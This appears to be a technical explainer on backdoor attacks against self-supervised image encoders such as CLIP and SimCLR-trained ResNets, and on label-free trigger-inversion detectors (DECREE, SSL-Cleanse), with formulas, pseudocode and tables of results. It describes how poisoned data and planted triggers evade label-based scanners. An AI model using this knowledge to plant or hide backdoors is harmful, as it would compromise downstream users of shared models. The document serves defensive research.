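# Label-free trigger inversion for detecting backdoored self-supervised image encoders

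## Backdoored image encoders and why label-based scanners miss them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector called an embedding, usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. Images with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions, so a small classifier that takes embeddings as input can learn a new task from relatively few labeled examples. Because training a strong encoder from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, many users download a pretrained one.

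Whoever trained an image encoder, or supplied some of its training images, may have planted a backdoor (also called a trojan) in it. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when an input carries a trigger, a particular change to the image such as a white square in one corner. A classifier built on a backdoored encoder works normally on ordinary images but assigns images with the trigger to a class the attacker chose.

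Label-free trigger inversion looks for a backdoor in the encoder itself, before anyone builds a classifier on it. The defender uses gradient optimization on unlabeled images to reconstruct a small image change that makes the encoder's embeddings of different images similar, and treats an unusually small change as evidence of a backdoor. The two main methods in the literature are DECREE, from *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), and SSL-Cleanse, from the paper of that name (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023; published at ECCV 2024). Both adapt an older technique that works on classifiers and needs their labels.

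### How an encoder learns without labels

Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on similarities of this sort instead of on labels. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, explain the idea through SimCLR, a widely used method. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, blurring and similar operations. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and copies of different images form a negative pair. The encoder embeds all 2N copies, a small extra network maps each embedding to a second vector, and for every positive pair (i, j) the training minimizes

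ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here, s is the cosine similarity of the second vectors, the sum runs over every copy k other than i, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls as the vectors for the two copies of one image become more similar to each other and less similar to the vectors for copies of other images.

MoCo uses the same pull and push. BYOL uses only the pull, so it has no negative pairs. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, applies both across two encoders, raising the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowering it for mismatched pairs.

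Labels enter only when someone uses the encoder for classification. In a linear probe, the user embeds labeled images and trains a simple classifier on the embeddings. CLIP can also classify images without labeled images or further training. This zero-shot classifier embeds one caption per class, such as "a photo of a truck", and assigns each image to the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's embedding.

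### What an attack leaves in the encoder

A classifier built on an encoder divides the embedding space into regions, one per class. If the encoder maps every triggered image into the "truck" region, the classifier will label them all "truck", even though it was trained honestly on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that a downstream classifier assigns to the target class. Attacks differ in how much control they need and in how clear a trace they leave, which matters a good deal for detection.

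Jia and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the training. This could be the provider, or a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it, for example on GitHub. The attacker trains the encoder to give any image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as a chosen reference image, while barely changing the embeddings of clean images. The embeddings of triggered images therefore fall in a small region, which Feng and colleagues call the dense area. They measured the effect on 1,024 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In a backdoored encoder, the average similarity between the images' embeddings was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

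An encoder's backdoor does not show up in ordinary use. When Jia and colleagues added one to an encoder that Google had trained on the ImageNet photo collection, a traffic-sign classifier built on it assigned 98.93 percent of triggered images to the target class, compared with 5.47 percent for a classifier built on the clean encoder. Accuracy on clean images rose from 76.53 to 78.42 percent. One encoder can also hold several backdoors. With three triggers for three different downstream tasks, the attack success rates ranged from 93 to 100 percent.

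Another experiment shows that the attack depends on the downstream classifier. Of three truck photographs used as reference images, one gave a high success rate and two gave low ones, because the downstream classifier did not recognize those two as trucks. The encoder determines where triggered images land in feature space, but the label for that location depends on a classifier that may not exist yet.

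An attacker without access to the training process can still poison the data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who posts triggered images of one category on the web and waits for a scraper to collect them. Their attack, SSL-Backdoor, uses a patch trigger, which replaces a small region of the image. The patch looks the same in every copy of an image and appears only with the target category. They suggest that this is why an encoder trained to give altered copies of an image similar outputs learns to detect the patch and treat it as part of the category. Older self-supervised methods that don't train the encoder this way, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from the image, were largely immune.

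The trace is much looser than BadEncoder's. Saha and colleagues ran the attack with ten pairs of target and trigger on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes and 5,000 validation images. With the backdoored BYOL encoders, a linear classifier wrongly assigned an average of 1,442 patched images to the target class, compared with 15 for clean encoders. For MoCo, the averages were 461 and 23. A plot of the embeddings shows the patched images near the target category in the backdoored encoder and scattered in the clean one. Some patched images also end up in neighboring categories. In a test on the full ImageNet with Rottweilers as the target, the five classes that received the most patched images were all breeds of dog.

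CTRL, the attack that Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) describe in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, also works through poisoned images alone, but its trigger is pervasive: a faint pattern spread over the whole image through its frequency content, which cropping does not remove. They explain the effect with a simplified model. Suppose a triggered image of the target class has the embedding (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), a mixture of the clean image x and the trigger r. The similarity between two altered copies, with x⁺ and r⁺ standing for the second copy, then expands into

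(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ]

Training increases the whole sum, including the last term, which measures how closely the trigger resembles the target class. The ordinary objective of self-supervised learning therefore draws the two together. Li and colleagues note that real encoders mix in this linear way only approximately, but their measurements follow the predicted shape. As the trigger gets stronger, the share of target-class images among the nearest neighbors of triggered images rises from zero to 100 percent, then falls back to zero once the trigger overwhelms everything else.

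At the peak, triggered images sit in the middle of the target class and form no separate cluster. SCAn, which detects triggered inputs from the statistics of their embeddings, caught 28 percent of CTRL's triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. It caught 97 percent for a patch backdoor in an ordinary supervised classifier.

CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 62 to 85 percent, depending on the training method, compared with 33 to 53 percent for SSL-Backdoor. On ImageNet-100, CTRL's rate was only 20 to 39 percent. The 99 percent in the paper's abstract requires a much stronger trigger at test time. The attack also affected downstream tasks that lack the target class. A CIFAR-10 classifier built on an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 had 55.7 percent accuracy on clean images and 20.5 percent on triggered ones. When a downstream task had no "truck" class, the classifier tended to assign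 triggered images to related classes such as "bus" and "train".

*CorruptEncoder* (2022) is another data-poisoning attack. It reports much higher success rates than SSL-Backdoor and less dependence on a large collection of target-class images.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor through image-text training. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired patched images with captions that describe the target. Poisoning 300 of 3 million pairs was enough for a 50 percent success rate against zero-shot classifiers. In an encoder with this backdoor, two unrelated images that both carry the patch have a similarity of 0.78, far above the 0.1 or so of natural images but well below BadEncoder's 0.99. Carlini and Terzis measured the gap between triggered and clean images with the backdoor z-score, which is the mean similarity of triggered pairs minus that of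 clean pairs, divided by the spread among clean pairs. (Their printed formula divides by the variance, but the values they report, around 5, fit the standard deviation.)

Researchers still use these attacks as test cases. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, used BadEncoder and CTRL for its self-supervised experiments.

### One trigger per label

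DECREE and SSL-Cleanse adapt Neural Cleanse, a technique that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for supervised classifiers. It relies on the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut to a particular label. Making a clean classifier call every image a stop sign requires repainting a large part of each image, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for "stop sign".

Neural Cleanse therefore takes each label in turn and optimizes a mask, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern, which sets the replacement color. It looks for the smallest mask that makes the model classify images from other classes as the chosen label. Reconstructing a working trigger from the model alone in this way is called trigger inversion. A classifier with ten classes yields ten inverted triggers, and Neural Cleanse compares their sizes. A trigger far smaller than the rest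 suggests a backdoor that targets the corresponding label. Neural Cleanse uses an Anomaly Index to measure how far each trigger's size lies from the median, and it counts a value above 2 as a detection.

ABS, also from 2019, by Yingqi Liu and colleagues, starts from individual neurons. Zheng and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as analyzing how a neuron behaves under different levels of stimulation. ABS treats a neuron as suspect if it can force one label regardless of the image, and reconstructs a trigger from it. Its score, REASR, is the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger. The tests below use a cut-off of 0.88.

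Both methods need a classifier with a list of labels, but an encoder outputs a vector and has no such list. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) likewise notes that many defenses from supervised learning depend on class labels, which CLIP does not have.

### Scanning a downstream classifier instead

The obvious workaround is to build a classifier on the suspect encoder and scan the classifier. In 2023, Feng and colleagues tried this with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. They gave it a BadEncoder backdoor whose target was an image of the digit "one" from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then built classifiers on the encoder for SVHN, STL-10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Zheng and colleagues repeated the test for SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, with the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" as the target.

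| Backdoor in the encoder | Tested by | Downstream task | Neural Cleanse index (cut-off 2) | ABS score (cut-off 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder type, target in SVHN | Feng and colleagues | SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| | | GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target in CIFAR-10 | Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
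| CTRL, target in CIFAR-10 | Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| | | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a defender using a label-based scanner must know which task the attacker targeted. An encoder can serve any number of tasks, and the training images for the targeted one may be private. If the defender scans a classifier built for a different task, the scan comes back clean and the next user receives the encoder with its backdoor intact.

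The SSL-Backdoor rows suggest that a missing target class is not the only difficulty. STL-10 has an airplane class, so the target label was available to scan, and Zheng and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper that SSL-Backdoor reached a 37 percent success rate on STL-10. Yet both scanners scored well below their cut-offs. Even on CIFAR-10, the scores barely passed the cut-offs, at 2.05 against 2 and 0.89 against 0.88.

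Knowing the task did not help detect CTRL. Li and colleagues had already found in 2022 that Neural Cleanse failed against it in all their trials, with a mean anomaly index of 0.72. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger with a small mask, so it is poorly suited to CTRL's trigger, which covers the whole image.

Neural Cleanse may also be unreliable when it scans a classifier for the task the attacker targeted. Jia and colleagues ran it on such classifiers in 2021, using encoders backdoored by BadEncoder, and it missed all three backdoors, with anomaly indices of 1.94 on GTSRB, 1.34 on SVHN and 1.25 on STL-10. The SVHN result conflicts with the 2.18 that Feng and colleagues got using the same attack and pre-training data. Feng and colleagues have broader evidence, since Neural Cleanse missed only one of 20 backdoored encoders with an SVHN target in their separate timing test, while Jia and colleagues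 report a single index per task. Neither paper explains the difference. Scanning the right classifier seems to detect BadEncoder often, but not reliably.

Zero-shot use also removes the classifier, because the user compares image embeddings with caption embeddings. Feng and colleagues conclude that existing scanners cannot be applied in this setting. A defender could treat a fixed list of captions as a classifier and invert one trigger per caption, but drawing up the list means guessing the target again, this time from everything that a caption can describe. A clean scan of a linear probe would not clear the encoder for zero-shot use either, because Carlini and Terzis observed that a backdoor can work against the zero-shot classifier even where it fails against a linear probe on the same encoder.

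Jia and colleagues made one earlier attempt to scan encoders directly. They adapted MNTD, a 2021 method that trains many clean and many backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They used 200 encoders of each kind for training and tested the classifier on six encoders. Its average accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance. They acknowledge that more training encoders might help, but producing them would be slow. MNTD's original design uses up to 2,048 models of each kind, and Feng and colleagues put the time to make one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning at 48 hours.

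### What the defender has to work with

DECREE and SSL-Cleanse assume nearly the same defender. She has white-box access to the encoder, so she can read its weights and compute the gradients that trigger inversion requires. She also has a modest number of unlabeled images, called the shadow dataset, which may be a small part of the pre-training data or, if those data are out of reach, come from another source. She does not know what the encoder will be used for or what the attacker's target is, and she need not have seen any poisoned images.

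DECREE and SSL-Cleanse are designed for different attacks. Feng and colleagues designed DECREE for backdoors with a fixed patch trigger that works on any image, chiefly those of BadEncoder and of Carlini and Terzis, in which the embeddings of triggered images form a compact, dense area. Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse for SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, in which the attacker only poisons unlabeled data and the embeddings of triggered images mix with those of a real category. The two methods therefore use different substitutes for the missing labels. DECREE requires only that all triggered embeddings resemble one another, wherever they fall in the embedding space. SSL-Cleanse sorts the unlabeled images into clusters and inverts triggers for each cluster, as Neural Cleanse does for each class.

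## Finding one small trigger that makes all embeddings alike

DECREE searches for the smallest single change that, when applied to every image in a batch, gives them all nearly the same embedding. Feng and colleagues motivate this search with their CIFAR-10 measurements, in which the attacker's trigger raised the average similarity between embeddings to 0.9904 in a backdoored encoder but only to 0.2922 in a clean one.

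Some rise in similarity is expected even in a clean encoder, because the images now share the trigger. The rise was small enough that, in a plot of the clean encoder's embeddings, images of different classes stayed well apart even when all of them carried the trigger.

### Why a small change reaches the dense area

Feng and colleagues compare the dense area, where a backdoored encoder places triggered images, to the target label in a supervised classifier. In their plots, this area lies in the middle of the clusters of clean images and close to them, so they claim that a small change can move any image there. A clean encoder, they say, has no such central area and its embeddings lie further apart, so bringing them together takes a larger change.

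The plots are weak evidence for this claim, since a two-dimensional plot of vectors with hundreds of dimensions distorts the distances between them. The attack's design is stronger evidence, because BadEncoder trains the encoder until a small patch determines the embedding, whatever the rest of the image shows. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, the patch was 10 by 10 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, or just under a tenth of the area. At least one small change therefore moves embeddings into the dense area, however far that area is from the clean clusters. A clean encoder has no such trained shortcut, so a change that works on every image has to outweigh the content of each one.

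DECREE measures how much the pixels of clean images must change to move their embeddings into the dense area. Feng and colleagues describe this statistic as an approximate distance from clean images to that area, but a small change in pixels can move an embedding a long way, so the size of the change may be a poor guide to the distance.

### The stamp, the loss and the constraint

A candidate trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern t. DECREE stamps it on an image x by computing, at each pixel,

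x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · t

The pattern has three color values per pixel. The mask has one value per pixel, m, which is between 0 and 1 and applies to all three colors. Where m is 1, the original pixel stays, and where m is 0, the pattern replaces it. At m = 0.7, the result is 70 percent original and 30 percent pattern. Intermediate values make gradient optimization possible, because the defender can calculate how a slight change in any mask or pattern value would affect the embeddings.

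DECREE stamps the same trigger on a batch of N images, runs them through the encoder E and computes the loss

L = −(1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos( E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q) )

where p and q each run over the whole batch. The loss is the average similarity over all pairs with a minus sign in front, so it equals −1 when all the embeddings point in the same direction. DECREE then looks for the smallest trigger for which L < β, with β set to −0.99. In other words, the average similarity must exceed 0.99.

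Feng and colleagues measure size with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Two pixels half replaced by the pattern therefore count as much as one fully replaced pixel.

DECREE's stated objective minimizes ‖m‖₁, the norm of the mask, but it should minimize the norm of 1 − m. In its stamping formula, m is the share of each pixel that is kept, and 1 − m is the share that the pattern replaces. Minimizing ‖m‖₁ would therefore favor erasing the image. With m = 0 everywhere, every stamped image is identical to the pattern, so all the embeddings coincide, the loss is −1 and the norm of m is zero. This holds for every encoder, clean or backdoored, so the result could not reveal a backdoor.

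The sizes in the paper show that Feng and colleagues measured the replaced part of the image. They give the planted white square of 10 by 10 pixels an L1 norm of 300, which is 100 pixels times three color channels, whereas the rest of the image would have a norm of 2,772. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of DECREE in *Poison-then-Hide* to test a new attack against it, and they explicitly measure the size of 1 − m.

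Replacing the whole image also satisfies the constraint for every encoder, so finding a trigger that satisfies it is not evidence of a backdoor. The defender has to judge by the trigger's size. DECREE measures this size with the PL1-norm, which is the trigger's L1 norm divided by the largest L1 norm an input can have, and classifies an encoder as backdoored if the PL1-norm is below 0.1.

### What an average similarity of 0.99 requires

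Feng and colleagues describe β only as a threshold that keeps the average similarity high. A calculation not in their paper shows how strict it is.

Let uₚ be the embedding of stamped image p, scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then simply the dot product of their scaled versions, and the double sum splits into two identical factors:

(1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q uₚ · u_q = [ (1/N) Σₚ uₚ ] · [ (1/N) Σ_q u_q ] = |ū|²

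Here, ū is the mean of the scaled embeddings, and |ū| is its length. The loss is therefore −|ū|², and β = −0.99 requires |ū| to exceed √0.99, or about 0.995.

The mean of several vectors of length 1 has length 1 only if they are all identical, and it gets shorter as they spread out. For the clean encoder, the mean embedding has a length of about 0.47 without the trigger and 0.54 with it. For the backdoored encoder, the mean embedding of triggered images has a length of 0.9952, so the attacker's own trigger only just meets the constraint.

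The length |ū| is also the average cosine between the embeddings and their common direction. A cosine of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of just under six degrees.

The double sum includes the pairing of each image with itself, which always has a similarity of 1. These self-pairs make the constraint slightly easier to meet. If c is the average similarity of distinct pairs, the overall average is 1/N + (1 − 1/N)c. Setting this to 0.99 gives

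c = (0.99 − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

With N = 128, the batch size in the paper, c is about 0.9899. The self-pairs barely affect it because they are only 128 of the 16,384 terms. The embeddings of two different stamped images must still be within roughly eight degrees of each other on average.

The constraint also leaves almost no room for images that the trigger fails to move. Suppose 127 of the 128 stamped images have exactly the same embedding and the last one does not respond to the trigger, so that its similarity to the others stays at an ordinary 0.22. The overall average is then

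(127² + 2 · 127 · 0.22 + 1) / 128² ≈ 0.988

which is below 0.99. A single unaffected image in the batch is enough to violate the constraint, even if all the others agree perfectly.

DECREE therefore searches for a trigger that works on practically every image. This suits BadEncoder, and for attacks of that type Feng and colleagues tested only backdoored encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99 percent. If a backdoor shifted the embeddings of only some images, the attacker's own trigger would fail the constraint, and the search would have to add to it until the other embeddings shifted too. The same is true of a backdoor that shifts every embedding but leaves them only loosely clustered, such as the image-text backdoor of Carlini and Terzis, with its similarity of 0.78.

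A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how similar an encoder's embeddings are before a trigger is added. An encoder that gives ordinary images fairly similar embeddings starts closer to 0.99, so it might need only a small trigger even without a backdoor. Comparing the two CIFAR-10 encoders doesn't test this, because they started at nearly the same similarity, 0.22 and 0.24.

### How the search runs

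Feng and colleagues outline the loop. It starts with a random trigger, stamps it on a batch of shadow images and uses the similarity of their embeddings to improve the mask and pattern, repeating until the trigger is as small as the constraint allows. The paper omits the details needed to reproduce the search exactly: how it enforces the constraint, which optimizer it uses, how many steps it takes and when it stops. The guide to their released code lists the Neural Cleanse code among its inspirations. According to the guide, the program saves each inverted trigger, the trigger's final L1 norm and a log of the optimization.

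Jin and colleagues do specify these details for their 2026 version. They replace the constraint with a penalty and minimize

PL1 + 10 · max(0, L − β) + 0.001 · TV(m)

The first term is the trigger's size as a fraction of the largest possible size. The second is zero when the average similarity is at least 0.99 and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The third uses total variation (TV), the sum of the differences between neighboring mask values, to slightly favor smooth masks over speckled ones. Feng and colleagues' formulation does not include this third term.

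The pseudocode below follows the steps in Feng and colleagues' outline and uses Jin and colleagues' settings. It computes the loss from the mean vector, which gives the same value as averaging over all pairs.

```
t ← random pattern
w ← random numbers, one per pixel

repeat 400 times:
    take a batch of unlabeled images x1 ... xN
    m ← w, squashed into the range 0 to 1
    a ← 1 − m                        # share of each pixel to replace

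    for each image p:
        x'p ← m · xp + a · t         # stamp the trigger
        up  ← E(x'p) / |E(x'p)|      # embed, scale to length 1

    L    ← −|mean of u1 ... uN|²
    size ← (L1 norm of a) / (largest possible L1 norm)
    loss ← size + 10 · max(0, L + 0.99) + 0.001 · TV(m)

    update t (learning rate 0.1) and w (learning rate 0.05) with Adam

return m, t, size
```

Adam is a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and only the mask and pattern change. For a CIFAR-10 image, these contain about 4,100 numbers (1,024 for the mask and 3,072 for the pattern). For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the usual size for ImageNet and CLIP encoders, they contain about 200,000.

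While the average similarity between embeddings is below 0.99, the penalty dominates the size term, and the updates bring the embeddings together even if the trigger has to grow. Once the similarity passes 0.99, the penalty disappears and the updates mainly shrink the mask. The embeddings then drift apart until the penalty returns. The search should therefore settle near this threshold, with a trigger just strong enough to meet the constraint.

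A penalty does not strictly enforce the constraint, however. With a weight of 10, an average similarity of 0.98 instead of 0.99 adds 0.1 to the loss, as much as replacing another tenth of the image. A shortfall of 0.005 adds 0.05, about as much as the entire area of a typical trigger that Feng and colleagues recovered from a backdoored encoder. The search can therefore end with a trigger that narrowly misses the constraint if it is sufficiently smaller than the triggers that meet it. The defender can check for this by computing L once more at the end.

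The weight also affects the result. A lower weight would let the search accept smaller triggers with less similar embeddings, for clean encoders too. A trigger size from one implementation is therefore not directly comparable with a cut-off chosen using another. This calls for caution when a later paper applies the 2023 cut-off of 0.1 to a DECREE result from its own code.

### Why the search needs no target

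Where Neural Cleanse's loss needs a label, DECREE's only compares the stamped images with one another.

The mean vector ū takes the place of a target label. Since L = −|ū|², the gradient of the loss with respect to each scaled embedding uₚ is −2ū/N, so reducing the loss means moving every embedding toward the current batch average. All the images share one trigger, so each update combines the pulls from 128 images into a single change to the mask and pattern. The average then shifts and the process repeats. The defender does not choose where the embeddings meet.

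In a backdoored encoder, the embeddings are likely to converge in the dense area. Once the pattern begins to resemble part of the attacker's trigger, the embeddings of many images move in the same direction, and their average similarity rises quickly even though the pattern replaces very little of each image. The search can find such a pattern without any information about the target image, the target class or the downstream task, and it needs only one run per encoder.

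An encoder with several backdoors would have several dense areas. Reaching any one of them meets the constraint, so a single run could show that the encoder is backdoored but would not show how many backdoors it has.

An inverted trigger shows that a small change to images can make their embeddings alike. Because the search has no target, it also does not identify the class a future classifier would assign to images with the trigger.

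### What the inverted triggers look like

Feng and colleagues show examples of inverted triggers for six combinations of training data, network and attack. The planted trigger was always a white square in the lower right corner, 10 by 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 images and 24 by 24 on the larger images. The table gives the L1 norm of each trigger, with its share of the largest possible norm in parentheses. ResNet is a family of image networks, and the number after the name is the number of layers.

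| Training data and network | Planted trigger | Inverted from a backdoored encoder | Inverted from a clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 300 (9.8%) | 144 (4.7%) | 473 (15.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 300 (9.8%) | 141 (4.6%) | 362 (11.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 300 (9.8%) | 131 (4.3%) | 586 (19.1%) |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 1,728 (1.1%) | 7,932 (5.3%) | 16,684 (11.1%) |
| CLIP, ResNet50, image as target | 1,728 (1.1%) | 8,060 (5.4%) | 25,205 (16.7%) |
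| CLIP, ResNet50, caption as target | 1,728 (1.1%) | 8,193 (5.4%) | 25,205 (16.7%) |

The pixels in the triggers recovered from backdoored encoders cluster and shift toward the lower right, where the attacker had put the white square, but they do not reproduce the square. Feng and colleagues point out that detection does not require an exact copy. The loss depends on the embeddings, so any pattern that produces the right embeddings works. The L1 norm does not depend on where the replaced pixels are either, so ten scattered pixels count the same as ten in a block.

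On CIFAR-10, the inverted trigger was less than half the size of the planted one. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger's features during the attack, so that part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. A separate test with different patch sizes fits this explanation. As the planted square grew from 5 by 5 to 14 by 14 pixels, its norm rose almost eightfold, from 75 to 588, while the average norm of the inverted trigger rose about fourfold, from 36 to 151.

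Color and texture mattered too. For squares of 10 by 10 pixels, the inverted triggers had an average norm of 114 when the square was white, 248 when it was purple, 250 when it was green and 50 when it had a random texture. Feng and colleagues averaged only five encoders for each case, but the differences are large for patches of the same area. The size of an inverted trigger evidently depends on how the encoder responds to the patch as well as on the patch's size.

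On the larger images, the inverted triggers are instead larger than the planted square, by a factor of more than four and a half. If the square itself brings the average similarity above 0.99, the search missed a much smaller solution.

The paper does not report the square's average similarity in these encoders, so it may have been too low. That is quite possible for the CLIP encoder with a caption as its target, since Carlini and Terzis measured 0.78 for the same type of attack. It is a less convincing explanation for the ImageNet encoder, which has a BadEncoder-type backdoor and an inverted trigger that is almost as oversized. More likely, the search, which had some 200,000 numbers to adjust from a random start, settled on a spread-out trigger that was good enough.

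The size of any inverted trigger that meets the constraint is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. Detection can still work with an overestimate, as long as clean encoders yield even larger triggers. In these examples, the triggers from clean encoders were 2.1 to 4.5 times as large as those from the matching backdoored encoders, with the narrowest gap on ImageNet.

The triggers from clean encoders also look different. Their masks are scattered over almost the whole image and aren't concentrated in any corner. This makes sense because the content that distinguishes a ship from a truck may be anywhere in the image, and the trigger has to override it wherever it is.

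Even so, a trigger with 11 to 19 percent of the largest possible norm was enough to make the clean encoders give unrelated images nearly the same embedding, although nobody had planted a backdoor in them. *DISTIL*, a 2025 paper on trigger inversion for classifiers, argues that inversion methods offer no assurance that the trigger they find is more than an adversarial perturbation, meaning a change that exploits an ordinary weakness of the network. This objection also applies to DECREE, whose loss cannot tell the two apart because both make the embeddings alike. DECREE distinguishes them only by size, and two of the clean encoders in the table, at 11.1 and 11.8 percent, are only slightly above the 10 percent threshold below which it reports a backdoor.

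## Finding a trigger for each cluster of unlabeled images

In SSL-Cleanse, Zheng and colleagues group the defender's unlabeled images by their embeddings, treat each group as a class, and search for a small trigger that moves images from the other groups into it. This produces a trigger for every group in the same encoder, so the defender can check whether one is much smaller than the rest. DECREE recovers a single trigger and can compare it only with a fixed cut-off.

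### Sorting the images

The groups come from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with K points called centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The resulting clusters serve as pseudo-labels, which are unnamed class labels that nobody has checked.

K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues call K the key parameter of the detector. A defender without labels can't count the classes, so she has to estimate K from the embeddings.

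Zheng and colleagues do this with the silhouette score, which measures how well each image fits its cluster. For image i, let a(i) be the mean distance from its embedding to the others in the same cluster. Then compute the mean distance to the members of each other cluster, and let b(i) be the smallest of these values. The silhouette score of the image is

s(i) = [ b(i) − a(i) ] / max{ a(i), b(i) }

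An image that lies 0.4 from its own cluster and 0.8 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.5. If the distances are swapped, it scores −0.5, which suggests that K-means put it in the wrong cluster. Scores lie between −1 and 1, and averaging them over all images gives one number for each candidate K.

### Sliding Window Kneedle

The defender plots the average score against K and looks for the curve's knee, the point beyond which more clusters bring little improvement. Kneedle, a general algorithm for finding knees, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and finds the point where the curve is furthest from the straight line joining its ends.

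Small irregularities in the curve can look like knees. K-means gives somewhat different results depending on where its centers start, so the score can jump at one value of K and fall back at the next. Sliding Window Kneedle, the variant that Zheng and colleagues introduce, first averages the score over neighboring values of K. With a window that extends w candidates to either side, the smoothed score is

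S̄(K) = [ S(K − w) + … + S(K) + … + S(K + w) ] / (2w + 1)

Suppose five successive candidates score 0.20, 0.31, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.33. The second score looks like a peak. Taking three-point averages removes this false peak, because the averages (0.24, 0.27 and 0.28) rise steadily.

Zheng and colleagues show the effect on ImageNet-100 for values of K from 10 to 150. Plain Kneedle stopped at the first knee, K = 20, while the smoothed curve had its first knee at K = 100, the true number of classes. Detection accuracy, the share of encoders correctly classified as clean or backdoored, rose from about 50 percent with K = 20 to 80 percent with K = 100. If half of the encoders in a test are clean, a detector that calls every encoder clean also has an accuracy of 50 percent.

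The result shows how much the choice of K matters, but it is weaker evidence that smoothing will find a good K on other datasets, because ImageNet-100 is curated and has a definite number of classes. Photographs from the web form nested groups, such as animals, dogs and Rottweilers, so their curve may have several real knees. Even the knee at 20 on ImageNet-100 might reflect broad categories instead of noise. Smoothing can remove a jump at a single value of K, but it does not reveal which level of detail an attacker had in mind.

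### Searching for a trigger for one cluster

Zheng and colleagues call the next step Representation-Oriented Trigger Reverse, where "representation" means embedding. For each target cluster, the search stamps a candidate trigger on images from the other clusters and compares their embeddings with those of randomly chosen images from that cluster. It then adjusts the trigger to make the embeddings more similar.

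The trigger again consists of a mask m and a pattern, which Zheng and colleagues write as Δ. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here, m = 0 keeps the original pixel and m = 1 replaces it, the reverse of DECREE's convention. A small mask therefore means a small trigger, so minimizing the mask works as written, without the correction that DECREE's printed objective needs.

For a stamped image x′, a random image y from the target cluster and an encoder f, the search uses two losses:

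L_patch = −cos( f(x′), f(y) ) + λ · |m|

L_pervasive = −cos( f(x′), f(y) ) + λ · ‖m · Δ‖

The first term falls as the angle between the stamped image's embedding and the cluster member's embedding shrinks. The second penalizes large triggers, and the weight λ sets how much a larger trigger must increase similarity to lower the total loss. In the patch loss, |m| is the size of the mask. In the pervasive loss, ‖m · Δ‖ is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the pattern multiplied by the mask.

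The paper labels both losses MSE, for mean squared error, although the formulas contain cosine similarities. For two vectors a and b of length 1, the label makes little difference, because

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

and reducing the squared distance is the same as raising the cosine. For embeddings of other lengths, a true squared error would also push the search to match the lengths. Someone who implements the method from the label instead of the formula could therefore end up with a different search.

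The complete procedure looks like this:

```
choose K with Sliding Window Kneedle
split the unlabeled images into clusters D1 ... DK

for each cluster Di:
    for each loss (patch, pervasive):
        start with a mask m and a pattern Δ
        repeat:
            take images x from the other clusters
            take random images y from Di
            x' ← (1 − m) · x + m · Δ
            compute the loss from f(x'), f(y), m and Δ
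            update m and Δ; adjust λ
        keep m and Δ

compare the sizes of the triggers across clusters
```

The stamped images should come from outside the target cluster. Images already in the cluster need no trigger, so searching with them would not show how easily a trigger can move other images into it.

### Why each cluster gets two triggers

The two losses correspond to SSL-Backdoor's patch and CTRL's pervasive trigger. A patch completely replaces a few pixels, whereas a mask that reproduces CTRL's pattern must be above zero almost everywhere.

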